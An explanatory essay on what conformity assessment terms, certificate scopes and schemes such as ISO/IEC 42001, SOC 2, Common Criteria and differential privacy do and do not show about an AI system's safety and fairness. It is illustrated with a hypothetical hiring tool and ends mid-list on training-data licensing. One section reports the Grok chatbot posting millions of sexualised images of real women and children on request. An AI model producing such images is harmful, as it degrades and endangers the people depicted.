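# Whether meeting a technical standard shows that an AI system is safe and ethical

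## What a standard, a certificate and an assurance claim are

A technical standard is a published document of requirements or guidance that a recognised body has agreed on. The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An independent body can check a product, a service or an organisation against a standard, and may issue a certificate if it finds that the requirements are met. Makers of food, toys and medical devices have worked under this arrangement for decades.

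Standards and certification came late to AI but spread quickly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. AI developers and vendors hold certificates for information security, for privacy, for licensed training data and, since ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, for how they manage their AI work. Buyers, regulators and the public often read these certificates as evidence that a system is safe and ethical, which means inferring a broad conclusion from a narrow finding. To judge that inference, readers need some vocabulary, because several of the words involved have technical meanings much narrower than their everyday ones.

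### Requirements, conformity and who does the checking

Most of the terms come from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". A requirement may be detailed (passwords have at least twelve characters) or general (the organisation controls access to personal data). An unwritten expectation does not count, even if it is reasonable.

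Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, process, service, design, data set, claim, person or organisation. ISO/IEC do not define "conformity". Here it means only that an object fulfils the requirements stated in a standard.

An assessor first selects what to look at and then examines it. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, as when a laboratory measures how often a classifier errs on a fixed set of cases. Inspection relies more on professional judgement, especially where the requirement is general. In an audit, the assessor gathers information and evaluates how far the object fulfils requirements that must exist before the audit starts. An auditor who finds a danger that no requirement covers may well mention it, but the danger does not affect the result. A review and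 a decision follow, and then attestation, which means issuing a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. The issuer can later suspend or withdraw the statement. ISO/IEC add that the assurance it conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

The type of assessment depends on who performs it. A vendor that assesses its own product, or has a consultant do so under its control, performs a first-party assessment and issues a declaration. A second party, such as a purchaser, a consumer organisation or a regulator acting for the public, has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no such interest, and only a third party's attestation is certification. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page, ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" holds a certificate from some other body.

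Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific activity. Each EU member state has a single accreditation body. According to European cooperation for Accreditation, the association of these bodies, this rule is meant to stop certifiers from shopping around for the easiest accreditor. The association advises anyone holding a certificate to look for the accreditation mark and then find out whether the accreditation covers the activity in question. A body accredited to certify quality management is not automatically accredited to certify AI management. Certifiers can often operate without accreditation.

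Assurance is the least precise of these terms. Here it means justified confidence in a stated claim, together with the evidence and argument that justify it. A certificate can be one piece of that evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Verification alone covers only what the company chose to claim. ISO/IEC reserve "verification" for claims about past events and results already obtained. Most buyers want to know about future use, but for claims about intended future use ISO/IEC offer only "validation", a confirmation that the claim is plausible.

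### Products, management systems and persons

Certifying a product means finding that it meets the requirements for its kind, and certifying a person means finding that they have a defined competence. A management system, which can also be certified, is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation directs some part of its work. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a presentation from an American accreditation body, lists a separate standard for the certifiers of each: ISO/IEC 17065 for products, 17024 for persons and 17021-1 for management systems.

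Readers often confuse certification of a management system with certification of a product. ISO's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), a guide for committees that write standards, states that certification to a management system standard applies to the management system and "not the organization or its products and services themselves". In *Management System Standard Certification*, the certification body BSI allows clients to put its mark on their websites, vans and business cards, but not on products.

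AI certificates can cover applications, people or management systems. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) cites CertX as a scheme that certifies AI applications directly, and programmes from IEEE and TÜV SÜD that certify individuals, in the hope that competent people will build better applications. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard and, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out, not a technical specification for individual systems. European standard-setters appear to think the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a product matters. For third-party assessment of systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) names ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certification, as the preferred standard.

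### A hiring tool with four documents

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. An employer uses it to rank five hundred applicants for one post and interviews the top twenty. The vendor runs the tool as an online service and retrains the model every few months. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, place systems that screen and rank candidates in the AI Act's high-risk class and say that managing bias is critical for such systems.

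The vendor shows the employer four documents. One is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's security controls. Vendors advertise it as a certificate, though strictly it is a report. The other three are certificates. One covers how the vendor handles personal data, one confirms that the vendor had permission to use the material on which it trained the model, and one is for ISO/IEC 42001. Even if all four are genuine, the employer would still like to know whether the tool is safe and ethical, and each of those words covers several things.

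Safety here means freedom from serious harm. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the most capable general-purpose systems, distinguish harm from intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects that emerge as many people use a system. The hiring tool could cause harm in each of these ways. A recruiter could use it to screen out union members. It could misread foreign diplomas. A thief could copy the applicants' files. If every large employer bought the tool, the same people might be rejected by all of them. Evidence that settles whether the tool is safe in one of these respects is almost useless for judging the others.

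Ethics covers fairness, respect for people's rights, honesty about how a decision came about, and more. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes the AI assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Other lists divide the subject differently, and no list has official standing over the rest. On any of them, a system can do well on one item and badly on another, and doing well on one sometimes makes another harder. For example, to find out whether the tool puts applicants from an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, somebody has to know which applicants belong to that minority. A privacy assessor would approve of a vendor that collects as little personal data as it can, but that vendor does not have this information.

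### From "certified" to "safe and ethical"

Some writers on AI governance go directly from certification to the conclusion that a system is safe and ethical. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) describes certification as an official statement that a system adheres to ethical principles and safety protocols, and as a sign that it "meets the highest standards of quality and safety". The employer can reach that conclusion from the vendor's four documents only if six things are true.

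1. The certificate covers this system in this use.
2. The certified property includes or implies the wider ones, the safety and ethical qualities that the employer cares about.
3. The wider properties can take the form of requirements that an assessor can check.
4. Where the assessor certified a process, that process yields safe and fair systems.
5. What held for the assessed part and version holds for the whole system in use now.
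6. The certificate is true.

Premise 1 is the easiest to overlook. Every certificate has a scope, and the hiring tool may lie outside it. The accountant may have examined the vendor's payroll product, and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover an office that has no involvement with the tool. Any conclusion about the tool drawn from any of the four documents depends on this premise, and the employer can usually check whether it holds by reading the document.

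The first problem is with premise 2. A tool can be secure, handle personal data properly and be trained only on licensed material, and still be unfair. Adding certificates does not solve this, because they may all leave out the same thing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers a test for such gaps. It calls a part of a system "compliant yet ungoverned" when the system satisfies every rule that applies to it, no rule imposes a duty specific to that part, and a harm can start there which the satisfied rules would neither have prevented nor recorded. The paper's example is an X-ray reader that in some clinics also books the patient's follow-up with no human involved. The test is mainly designed for laws, but it applies fairly easily to certificates. In the hiring tool, the ungoverned part is the ranking.

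Whether the vendor could obtain a certificate for fairness depends on premise 3. An assessor can check whether the vendor encrypts applicants' files, but cannot check whether it treats applicants fairly until someone has decided what counts as fair treatment. All four documents rely on this premise when a reader treats them as evidence of fairness, because nobody can show that a property implies fairness without first defining fairness. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves some of that work to the vendor, because a management system is partly a means for an organisation to set its own objectives.

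Premise 4 matters most for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding technical assurance to such audits, states that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the tool must also assume that organisations with good AI management build good tools. Because security controls are largely things that staff do, the SOC 2 report also depends on the premise, though to a lesser extent. The privacy certificate depends on it too if its issuer looked at procedures. The training-data certificate mostly does not, because it concerns whether the vendor had permission for the material.

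Premise 5 covers two problems. The first is what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", which are wrong conclusions that come from judging a whole system by one component or a simplified picture of it. The second is that the vendor retrains the model every few months, so the assessors saw an earlier version. The premise applies to all four documents, but it weakens a finding about the vendor's staff procedures less than one about the contents of a training set.

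Accreditation is useful mainly as support for premise 6. A certificate can be false because the assessor was careless, incompetent or too friendly with the client, or because the vendor hid something. Accreditation makes these failings in the assessor less likely, but it does less to prevent a vendor from hiding something.

| Document | What the issuer looked at | Is premise 4 needed? | Hardest step to a fair and safe hiring tool |
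|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Security controls | In part | Premise 2: from protected files to fair rankings |
| Privacy certificate | Handling of personal data | If it covers procedures | Premise 2: from careful handling of data to fair use of it |
| Licensed-data certificate | Permission to use the training material | Hardly | Premise 2: from permission to what the model learned |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's AI management system | Yes, heavily | Premise 4: from a well-run vendor to a good tool |

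If one of the premises fails, the certificate gives the employer no reason to think the tool is safe and fair, though the tool may still be both.

### A checked minimum

People who run certification schemes often claim much less than this. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) was the world association of accreditation bodies until it merged into a larger one in 2026. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by the IAF and ISO, covers the general standard for quality management. It says a customer may expect a certified organisation to understand the legal requirements on its products, to monitor them, and to correct faults and look for their causes. The certificate does not ensure that every product conforms, or imply that the product is superior or has itself been certified.

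Even when a standard is about safety, as ISO 22000 is for food, certification does not guarantee that every product is safe. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* warns that a certified producer may still have to recall products, that the certificate is not a product certificate, and that it does not mean a certifier has verified full compliance with the law. A buyer of AI therefore has little reason to expect a stronger guarantee from a certificate for information security.

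On this view, a certificate shows that a minimum was met, but it is not a guarantee. Someone competent and independent checked on a known date and found a known list of things in place. This is useful because an employer choosing among twenty vendors cannot audit them all, and a vendor that has never decided who may open the applicants' files is a riskier choice than one that has. The claim also needs much less support, since it does not cover the wider properties and so does not depend on premises 2 and 3.

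Premise 4 is harder to set aside. The main outcome that IAF and ISO attach to ISO 9001 is that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". This is a claim about products, but it rests on a check of management. The modest defence can therefore make a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim, that the organisation met the listed requirements when the auditor looked, is secure as long as the certificate is true. The stronger claim is that such organisations usually produce conforming products, which is an empirical matter and needs evidence about the products. It also covers only what the customer and the law require. If neither has a requirement about applicants with career gaps, the vendor can meet all their requirements and still sell a tool that ranks those applicants last.

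## How the scope of a certificate is set

Premise 1 holds only if the certificate covers this system in this use, which depends on choices people made before the assessor arrived. They chose the object to certify, such as a product or a management system, and which offices, teams and services belong to it. They also decided which requirements apply, what to leave out and what period the finding covers. The standard fixes the kind of object and some of the requirements, the certifier sets the dates under the scheme's rules, and the vendor decides most of the rest.

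The ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and Common Criteria schemes all deal with computer security, but they differ in how much the vendor can decide and on which points.

### ISO/IEC 27001: a boundary and a list of controls

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Under clause 4.3, which Tamura (2025) quotes in *ISO 27001 Certification*, the organisation itself "shall determine the boundaries and applicability" of its management system. It must consider the issues it faces, what customers, regulators and other interested parties require of it, and where its work depends on other organisations. Tamura, who works for the audit firm Schellman, notes that the rules on scoping fill only about half a page. The boundary can follow a product, a service line or a business unit, or cover the whole organisation. ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024), which sets rules for the bodies that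 certify these systems, also allows a scope that covers a single function across a group of companies.

Tamura advises companies to start with the information that customers expect them to protect, and then to include every system, person and place that handles it. A vendor of the hiring tool that followed this advice would include the database of applications, the engineers who can open it and the support staff who see applicants' files. But clause 4.3 only obliges the vendor to consider these, so it could start with its payroll department instead. Small companies are less able to leave parts of the business out of scope, because the same few people do several jobs and are hard to separate. Their scope often covers the whole business.

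The certificate then states its scope, which may take one sentence or many pages. The certifier Bureau Veritas (2026) used one sentence for Denmark's standards body, whose certificate covers information security in developing and selling standards, in courses and advisory work, and in answering certain trade enquiries. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Microsoft is 21 pages long. Its scope begins with the management system that supports Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services in Microsoft's public and government clouds, so a customer who uses something else has to read further to see whether it is covered.

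The scope statement defines where the management system applies. A second document, the Statement of Applicability, sets out which security measures, or "controls", the organisation has committed to. DEWR's *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, a guide from the Australian government's employment department, describes it as a complete list of candidate controls, in which the organisation marks each one as applicable or not and gives its reasons. Most organisations start from Annex A of the standard, which has had 93 controls since 2022, down from 114, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27006-1*, a consultancy's commentary on the rules for certifiers, quotes a note under which an organisation may hold the certificate even if none of its necessary controls come from Annex A. Two certified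 vendors could therefore, in principle, have no controls in common.

Accounts differ on how closely auditors look at the controls. DEWR tells organisations to expect an auditor to walk around and check that each control works as described. ISO27001security says auditors look at the controls only enough to confirm that the management system is running. Both may be right about different audits, since auditors work from samples. EY CertifyPoint cites the limits of sampling on one of its certificates for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

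Certificates to ISO/IEC 27001 identify the Statement of Applicability by version. The Danish certificate cites version 103, approved on 27 May 2026, and a certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to AWS cites version 2023.02, dated 12 September 2023. A buyer can therefore ask for the exact document that the auditor used. Some vendors make it easy to get. Salesforce's *ISO Statement of Applicability (EN)*, which customers can download, lists the controls that the company chose to leave out. ISO27001security complains that naming the document on the certificate discourages companies from updating it when they discover a new risk, though the Danish document, at version 103, seems to have been updated often anyway.

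### SOC 2: categories, services and a period

The accountant in a SOC 2 examination uses criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sorts them into five categories.

- Security concerns protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage.
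- Availability concerns whether the system is there when users need it.
- Processing integrity concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
- Confidentiality concerns information that the vendor has to keep restricted, such as trade secrets.
- Privacy concerns personal information, from its collection to its disposal.

Only security is compulsory in a SOC 2 examination, but this is hard to see from AICPA's text, which lets the accountant report on any category alone or in combination. The accounting firm Schneider Downs explains that every examination must use a set of "common criteria" shared by all five categories, and that these are also the criteria for security. SANS, which trains security staff, says 99.9% of SOC 2 reports include security.

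The vendor chooses the other categories and which of its services to include. In *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, Hicks, Dettloff and Parikh recommend weighing the money and staff time each extra category takes against what customers want. They think security, availability and confidentiality apply to most organisations, while processing integrity and privacy may not. For a tool that ranks people by their CVs, an applicant would probably care most about processing integrity and privacy.

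When a vendor adds a category, how much it must achieve within it depends on the vendor's own objectives. Many of the criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination those objectives come from the vendor's commitments to its customers and its own requirements for the system. AICPA states that the availability objective sets no minimum level of performance. A vendor that promises to keep its service running 95% of the time and one that promises 99.9% could both receive a favourable opinion on availability.

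The period depends on the type of report. A Type I report concerns a single date, and the accountant gives an opinion only on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type II report covers at least three months and typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry in a reference guide to software quality. The accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked, and describes each test and its result. Suppose the vendor has a rule that engineers lose access to applicants' files on the day they leave the company. For a Type I report, the accountant checks whether the rule exists and would work if staff followed it. For a Type II report, the accountant picks some engineers who left during the period and looks up when their access ended. A SOC 3 report contains an opinion on whether the controls worked but does not describe the tests in detail, so a reader cannot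 see which controls the accountant tested or how.

### Common Criteria: the vendor writes the claim

Common Criteria is a scheme for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems and firewalls. The scope of a certificate is usually less than the whole product a customer buys. Before the evaluation, the vendor writes a document called the security target, which identifies the part and version of the product that the laboratory will evaluate, the threats it is meant to withstand, the security functions the vendor claims for it and the assumptions about how customers will use it. As atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) shows, the evaluators then judge whether the security controls are sufficient by reference to this document, so a threat that the vendor left out of it does not count against the product.

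The introduction to Common Criteria (2022) warns that evaluating irrelevant properties, or using unsuitable methods, "can result in meaningless evaluation results". It advises purchasers to look at which properties the laboratory evaluated, and how, before deciding whether the product suits their needs.

Some exclusions are easy to miss. The sec-certs page *Comparing certificates*, which compares data from Common Criteria documents, includes an evaluation of Cisco firewall software. The laboratory did not test clustering, a feature that joins several firewalls into one, and the evaluated configuration had some services switched off. A company that turns those services on, or runs its firewalls as a cluster, is using a configuration that was not evaluated. Other exclusions come from the scheme itself and apply to every evaluation. Common Criteria has no criteria, for example, for the mathematical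 quality of encryption algorithms or for administrative measures that are not directly related to the product's security functions.

Vendors often advertise the evaluation assurance level, a number from 1 to 7 that measures how deeply the laboratory checked the product. At level 1, "functionally tested", the laboratory tests the product against its specification and can do so without the developer's help. At level 7, "formally verified design and tested", the evidence includes formal mathematical methods. Common Criteria describes the levels as a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it, and defines assurance as grounds for confidence that the product meets its stated security requirements. If a file-erasing program is certified at level 6 and a firewall at level 2, a laboratory has looked much harder at whether the program does the few things its vendor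 claimed, but the program is not necessarily more secure. Higher levels also require a more demanding search for vulnerabilities, so the number gives some information about resistance to attack, but only within the limits of the security target.

### Scope statements for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard like ISO/IEC 27001, and its certificates work in much the same way. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists the four services the certificate covered: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later the auditors returned for a check and had no findings.

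AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, updated in February 2026, lists well over a hundred services covered by its certificates for other standards, including ISO/IEC 27001. The list excludes parts of some services, such as Bedrock Marketplace from Bedrock and Studio Lab from SageMaker AI. The image-analysis service Rekognition is on the list but was not among the four services in the announcement about AI management. A customer who knows only that "AWS is ISO certified" cannot tell which standard applies to which service.

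The hiring tool's vendor might well run its model on Bedrock and mention the AWS certificate in its brochure. That certificate covers AWS's own process for managing AI across the specified services. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that a customer is "not automatically certified by association". To be certified, the vendor would have to define its own scope and show an auditor that it conforms.

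Suprema, a South Korean company that makes biometric access-control systems, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reports that the scope covers AI used across the BioStation series, the BioEntry series and the BioStar platform. These names only show where Suprema's management system applies, although they make the scope look like that of a product certificate. Suprema's chief executive said that customers need to know the AI is "not only accurate" but also responsibly governed and independently verified. The certificate is evidence about the governance, but a customer would want to see test results to judge the accuracy.

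### The rule on marks

To prevent this confusion, ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires those bodies to control how clients use their marks. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a summary by the accreditation body IAS, clause 8.3.1 bars clients from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that people could interpret as showing that the product conforms. This is why BSI lets clients put its mark on their vans but not on their goods.

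A client may print a statement on the packaging, but it must not imply that the product is certified. The statement must identify the client, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier. Clients may not suggest that a certificate covers activities or sites outside its scope, and they must amend their advertising if the scope shrinks. A certifier that finds a client breaking these rules must act, and can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publish the offence or go to court.

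Clause 8.3.1 also requires that there be no doubt about what was certified and who certified it. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considers a certifier called Global Certification Denmark in *Clients reference to certification body* (2024). The certifier is part of an international group with similarly named companies in many countries, so its clients must use the Danish body's own name rather than write just "Certified by Global Certification".

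The rule applies through contracts between certifiers and their clients, so it does not bind a reseller or a journalist who shortens "certified management system" to "certified product". It also has little force where the certifier has no accreditation to lose. A vendor can obey the rule and still leave a false impression. "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is a permissible statement about the company on its home page, but most visitors are there to look at products.

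### "Certified" and "developed in alignment with"

The rules on marks do not apply to a vendor that has no certificate and describes its tool as "developed in alignment with ISO/IEC 42001". ISO27001security distinguishes between asserting conformity and demonstrating it. A statement of alignment is only an assertion, and it may claim little. A formal declaration of conformity commits the vendor to having met specified requirements, whereas a vendor can claim alignment after reading the standard and adopting the parts it liked. AICPA properly uses the word in this looser sense when it describes its criteria as aligned to seventeen principles from an older framework for internal control, meaning that the criteria are organised around those principles.

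A small vendor that cannot afford an audit may have done all the work that a certificate would require, so a claim of alignment is not proof of bad faith. But the claim has no scope, Statement of Applicability or expiry date, and no outside body is responsible for it. The employer would have to ask which requirements the vendor met, for which system, and who checked.

### The case for narrow scopes

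There are good reasons to give a certificate a narrow scope, even though it can look like a trick. An auditor with a few days can learn a good deal about one service and the thirty people who run it. If the auditor had to cover everything a large company does in the same time, the sample would be thin and the certificate harder to rely on.

Narrow scopes are also cheaper, which matters most to small vendors. Tamura thinks it entirely reasonable for a company to limit the scope to one product when its customer wants a certificate for that product. Extending the scope later should be easier, because the management system will already be running and staff will know the process. If every certificate had to cover the whole company, many vendors would go without one, and buyers would know less than they do now.

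Comparability is a weaker argument for narrow scopes, at least for ISO/IEC 27001. Tamura observes that scope statements always differ between organisations because each tailors its own. Narrow scopes make products comparable only when someone other than the vendor sets them. In Common Criteria, users or a technical community typically write a protection profile, which is a set of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Vendors can then have their products evaluated against the same profile. Under a rule called exact conformance, a vendor's security target can contain only requirements from the profile, so a vendor cannot add requirements that favour its product or drop difficult ones.

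A narrow scope is suspicious when there is no obvious reason for it. Hicks and colleagues warn vendors that customers may object to a SOC 2 report that seems intentionally narrow, and they regard the minimal approach as a sign that a company cares more about compliance than about security. They also note that including another service takes little extra effort when a vendor manages its controls centrally. So if a vendor claims to run all its services in the same way but has left the hiring tool out of the report, the employer should ask why. Perhaps no customer has asked for the tool to be included, or perhaps the vendor runs it differently from its other services.

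### Two vendors, one certificate

Two hypothetical vendors, Alder and Birch, sell similar hiring tools. Both advertise themselves as "ISO/IEC 27001 certified", and both hold a valid certificate from the same certifier. Alder's certificate covers the development, operation and support of its hiring tool at all the company's sites. Birch's covers only its sales office in Leeds. Birch's engineers work in another city, and the Leeds office doesn't handle applicants' files.

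IAF (2021) advises organisations choosing a certifier to consider whether it is accredited. A buyer can sensibly ask the same question, but the answer does not distinguish these two vendors because they have the same certifier. That certifier may have done excellent work in Leeds, but the employer still needs to ask about the scope.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Which company and sites are on the certificate? | The whole company | The Leeds office |
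| Does the scope statement include building and running the hiring tool? | Yes | No, only sales and proposals |
| Which controls does the Statement of Applicability exclude, and why? | Few, none of them to do with the tool | Those on secure programming, because nobody in Leeds writes software |
| Who outside the boundary handles applicants' files? | The cloud provider | The cloud provider and all of Birch's engineers |
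| Has the scope changed since the first certificate? | It has grown | It has shrunk from two offices to one |

Birch has a valid reason for excluding the controls on secure programming, and an auditor would accept it. That reason is also the employer's clearest sign that the certificate does not cover the tool.

The same approach works for the other schemes. For a SOC 2 report, the employer should ask which services and categories it covers, whether it is Type I or Type II, and when the period ended. For a Common Criteria certificate, the employer should ask for the version, the configuration and the security target. If Birch is slow to answer, the employer can go to the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers, on request, to confirm whether a certificate is valid and to give the client's name and location and the certificate's standard and scope. In exceptional cases, the client can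 have some of this withheld, for example for security reasons.

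## What privacy, security and intellectual-property certificates establish

If the employer buys from Alder, whose certificate does cover the hiring tool, premise 1 holds. The employer must still establish premise 2, that the certified property includes or implies safety and fairness. A single counterexample disproves an implication. If a tool could meet every requirement in a standard and still reject good applicants because of their ethnicity, then meeting that standard does not imply fairness, even if the auditor did the work well.

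### Privacy procedures

ISO/IEC 27701 is the management system standard for privacy. Its 2019 edition builds on ISO/IEC 27001 and adds requirements for handling personal data. A certificate means that, within its scope, the organisation runs a system for managing personal data that meets those requirements. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for organisations and marks six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise, as in scope for all three of ISO/IEC 27701, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The consumer version of ChatGPT is not on the list.

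Article 42 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provides for a different kind of certificate. It covers processing operations, such as storing and ranking job applications, and lasts at most three years. A company may use the certificate as part of its evidence that it complies with the law, but certification does not reduce the company's legal responsibility or the regulators' powers. Regulators can still fine a company for processing that a certifier has approved, though they take the certification into account when they set the fine.

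The hiring tool could meet many privacy requirements and still do harm. Alder might tell applicants what it collects, take only what is on the CV, limit who can open the files, delete them after six months and send applicants a copy on request. Its model could still rank mothers returning to work near the bottom because it learned from past records that people with career gaps tended to leave sooner.

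As well as secrecy, the GDPR requires fair processing and accurate data, and it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. An Article 42 scheme with demanding criteria on these points could catch part of the problem, but the employer would have to read the criteria to find out. The accuracy rule is mainly about facts recorded about a person, and a system can unfairly rank an applicant last even when the CV contains no errors.

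### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on data, including the training of a model. Because it is exact, it is possible to prove what it leaves out. The idea is that the result should be nearly as likely whether or not any one record was in the data. In the usual notation, which Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, also use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible results,

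$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, typically less than one divided by the number of records.

If ε = 1, δ = 0 and each person contributes one record, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. If training without Ana's record would produce a certain kind of model 10% of the time, then training with it would do so between 3.7% and 27.2% of the time. This guarantees that anyone who studies the finished model can learn only a little about whether Ana was in the data, even with an attack that nobody has invented yet.

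The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. The factor is about 7.4 at ε = 2, almost 3,000 at ε = 8, and nearly nine million at ε = 16. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far lower, but a vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε tells the buyer very little. The buyer also needs to know what counts as one record. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each protected record was a sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A person whose details appeared in forty such sequences would have much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

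Differential privacy does not require accuracy or fairness, even indirectly, as two imaginary hiring tools show. Both ignore their training data. One ranks applicants at random, and the other follows a fixed rule that puts every man above every woman. Adding or removing a training record changes neither tool, so both satisfy the definition with ε = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. Yet the first is useless and the second is grossly discriminatory. Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but the people at risk from a hiring tool are mostly the applicants it ranks.

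### Security against intruders and safety for users

Security controls govern who can read a system's data, change the system or stop it from working. The *Trust & Security* page of SpaceXSI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, lists typical controls, including encryption, role-based access, daily backups of critical databases, weekly vulnerability scans, yearly penetration tests by outside specialists and security training for staff. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 deal with controls like these. The typical threat is an intruder or an employee who misuses access.

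An AI system can harm a user without any intruder, by doing what its maker built it to do or what another user asked of it. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a well-documented example. On 30 December 2025, xAI launched versions of Grok for businesses, promising "enterprise security and privacy built in from the ground up" in *Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* (2025). In the same days, users of the social network X were asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

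Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of these, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 and used a wider definition that included swimwear and covered men and children. It estimated just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, the latter extrapolated from 101 in the sample. In a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. The estimates differ because they use different definitions,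 but all describe harm on a very large scale.

xAI was advertising its security compliance at the time. The technology news site VentureBeat reported at the launch that, according to xAI, all tiers of Grok complied with SOC 2, and Techzine also reported that all editions did. The company has since confirmed on its own help pages that it is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant", in xAI's *Security*, last updated in May 2026, and again in SpaceXSI's *Security*, the October version under a newer company name. Details are available only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The public therefore cannot tell which services the accountant examined, or whether the period included those nine days. VentureBeat thought the chatbot on X seemed to be a completely separate product from the business versions, so the report may not have covered it at all.

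A wider scope would probably have made no difference. None of the controls on the company's list concerns what pictures the model may produce. The people who requested the pictures had permission to use the service, and the pictures did not result from a break-in. SOC 2 measures a vendor against its own commitments, and a service can keep its promises to the person who requests a picture while seriously harming the person in it. On 19 January 2026, three days before Conger and colleagues published their estimates, Grok was also added to a public registry of cloud security. The entry, in Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), is based on a yes-or-no questionnaire about which security controls exist.

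xAI did not claim that its SOC 2 report covered the content of images, so a reader who took the report as evidence about content would have made the mistake alone. A separate legal duty did deal with harm of this kind. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks that their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and so belonged in the assessment. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026.

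### Permission to train

Certificates for training data answer a complaint from writers, musicians and artists, many of whose works AI developers have copied without asking. Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, certifies generative AI models and the companies that make them. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every item of training data must fall into one of four categories:

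- a party with the necessary rights provided it for training, under a contract;
- it is available under an open licence that suits the use;
- it is in the public domain worldwide;
- the developer fully owns it.

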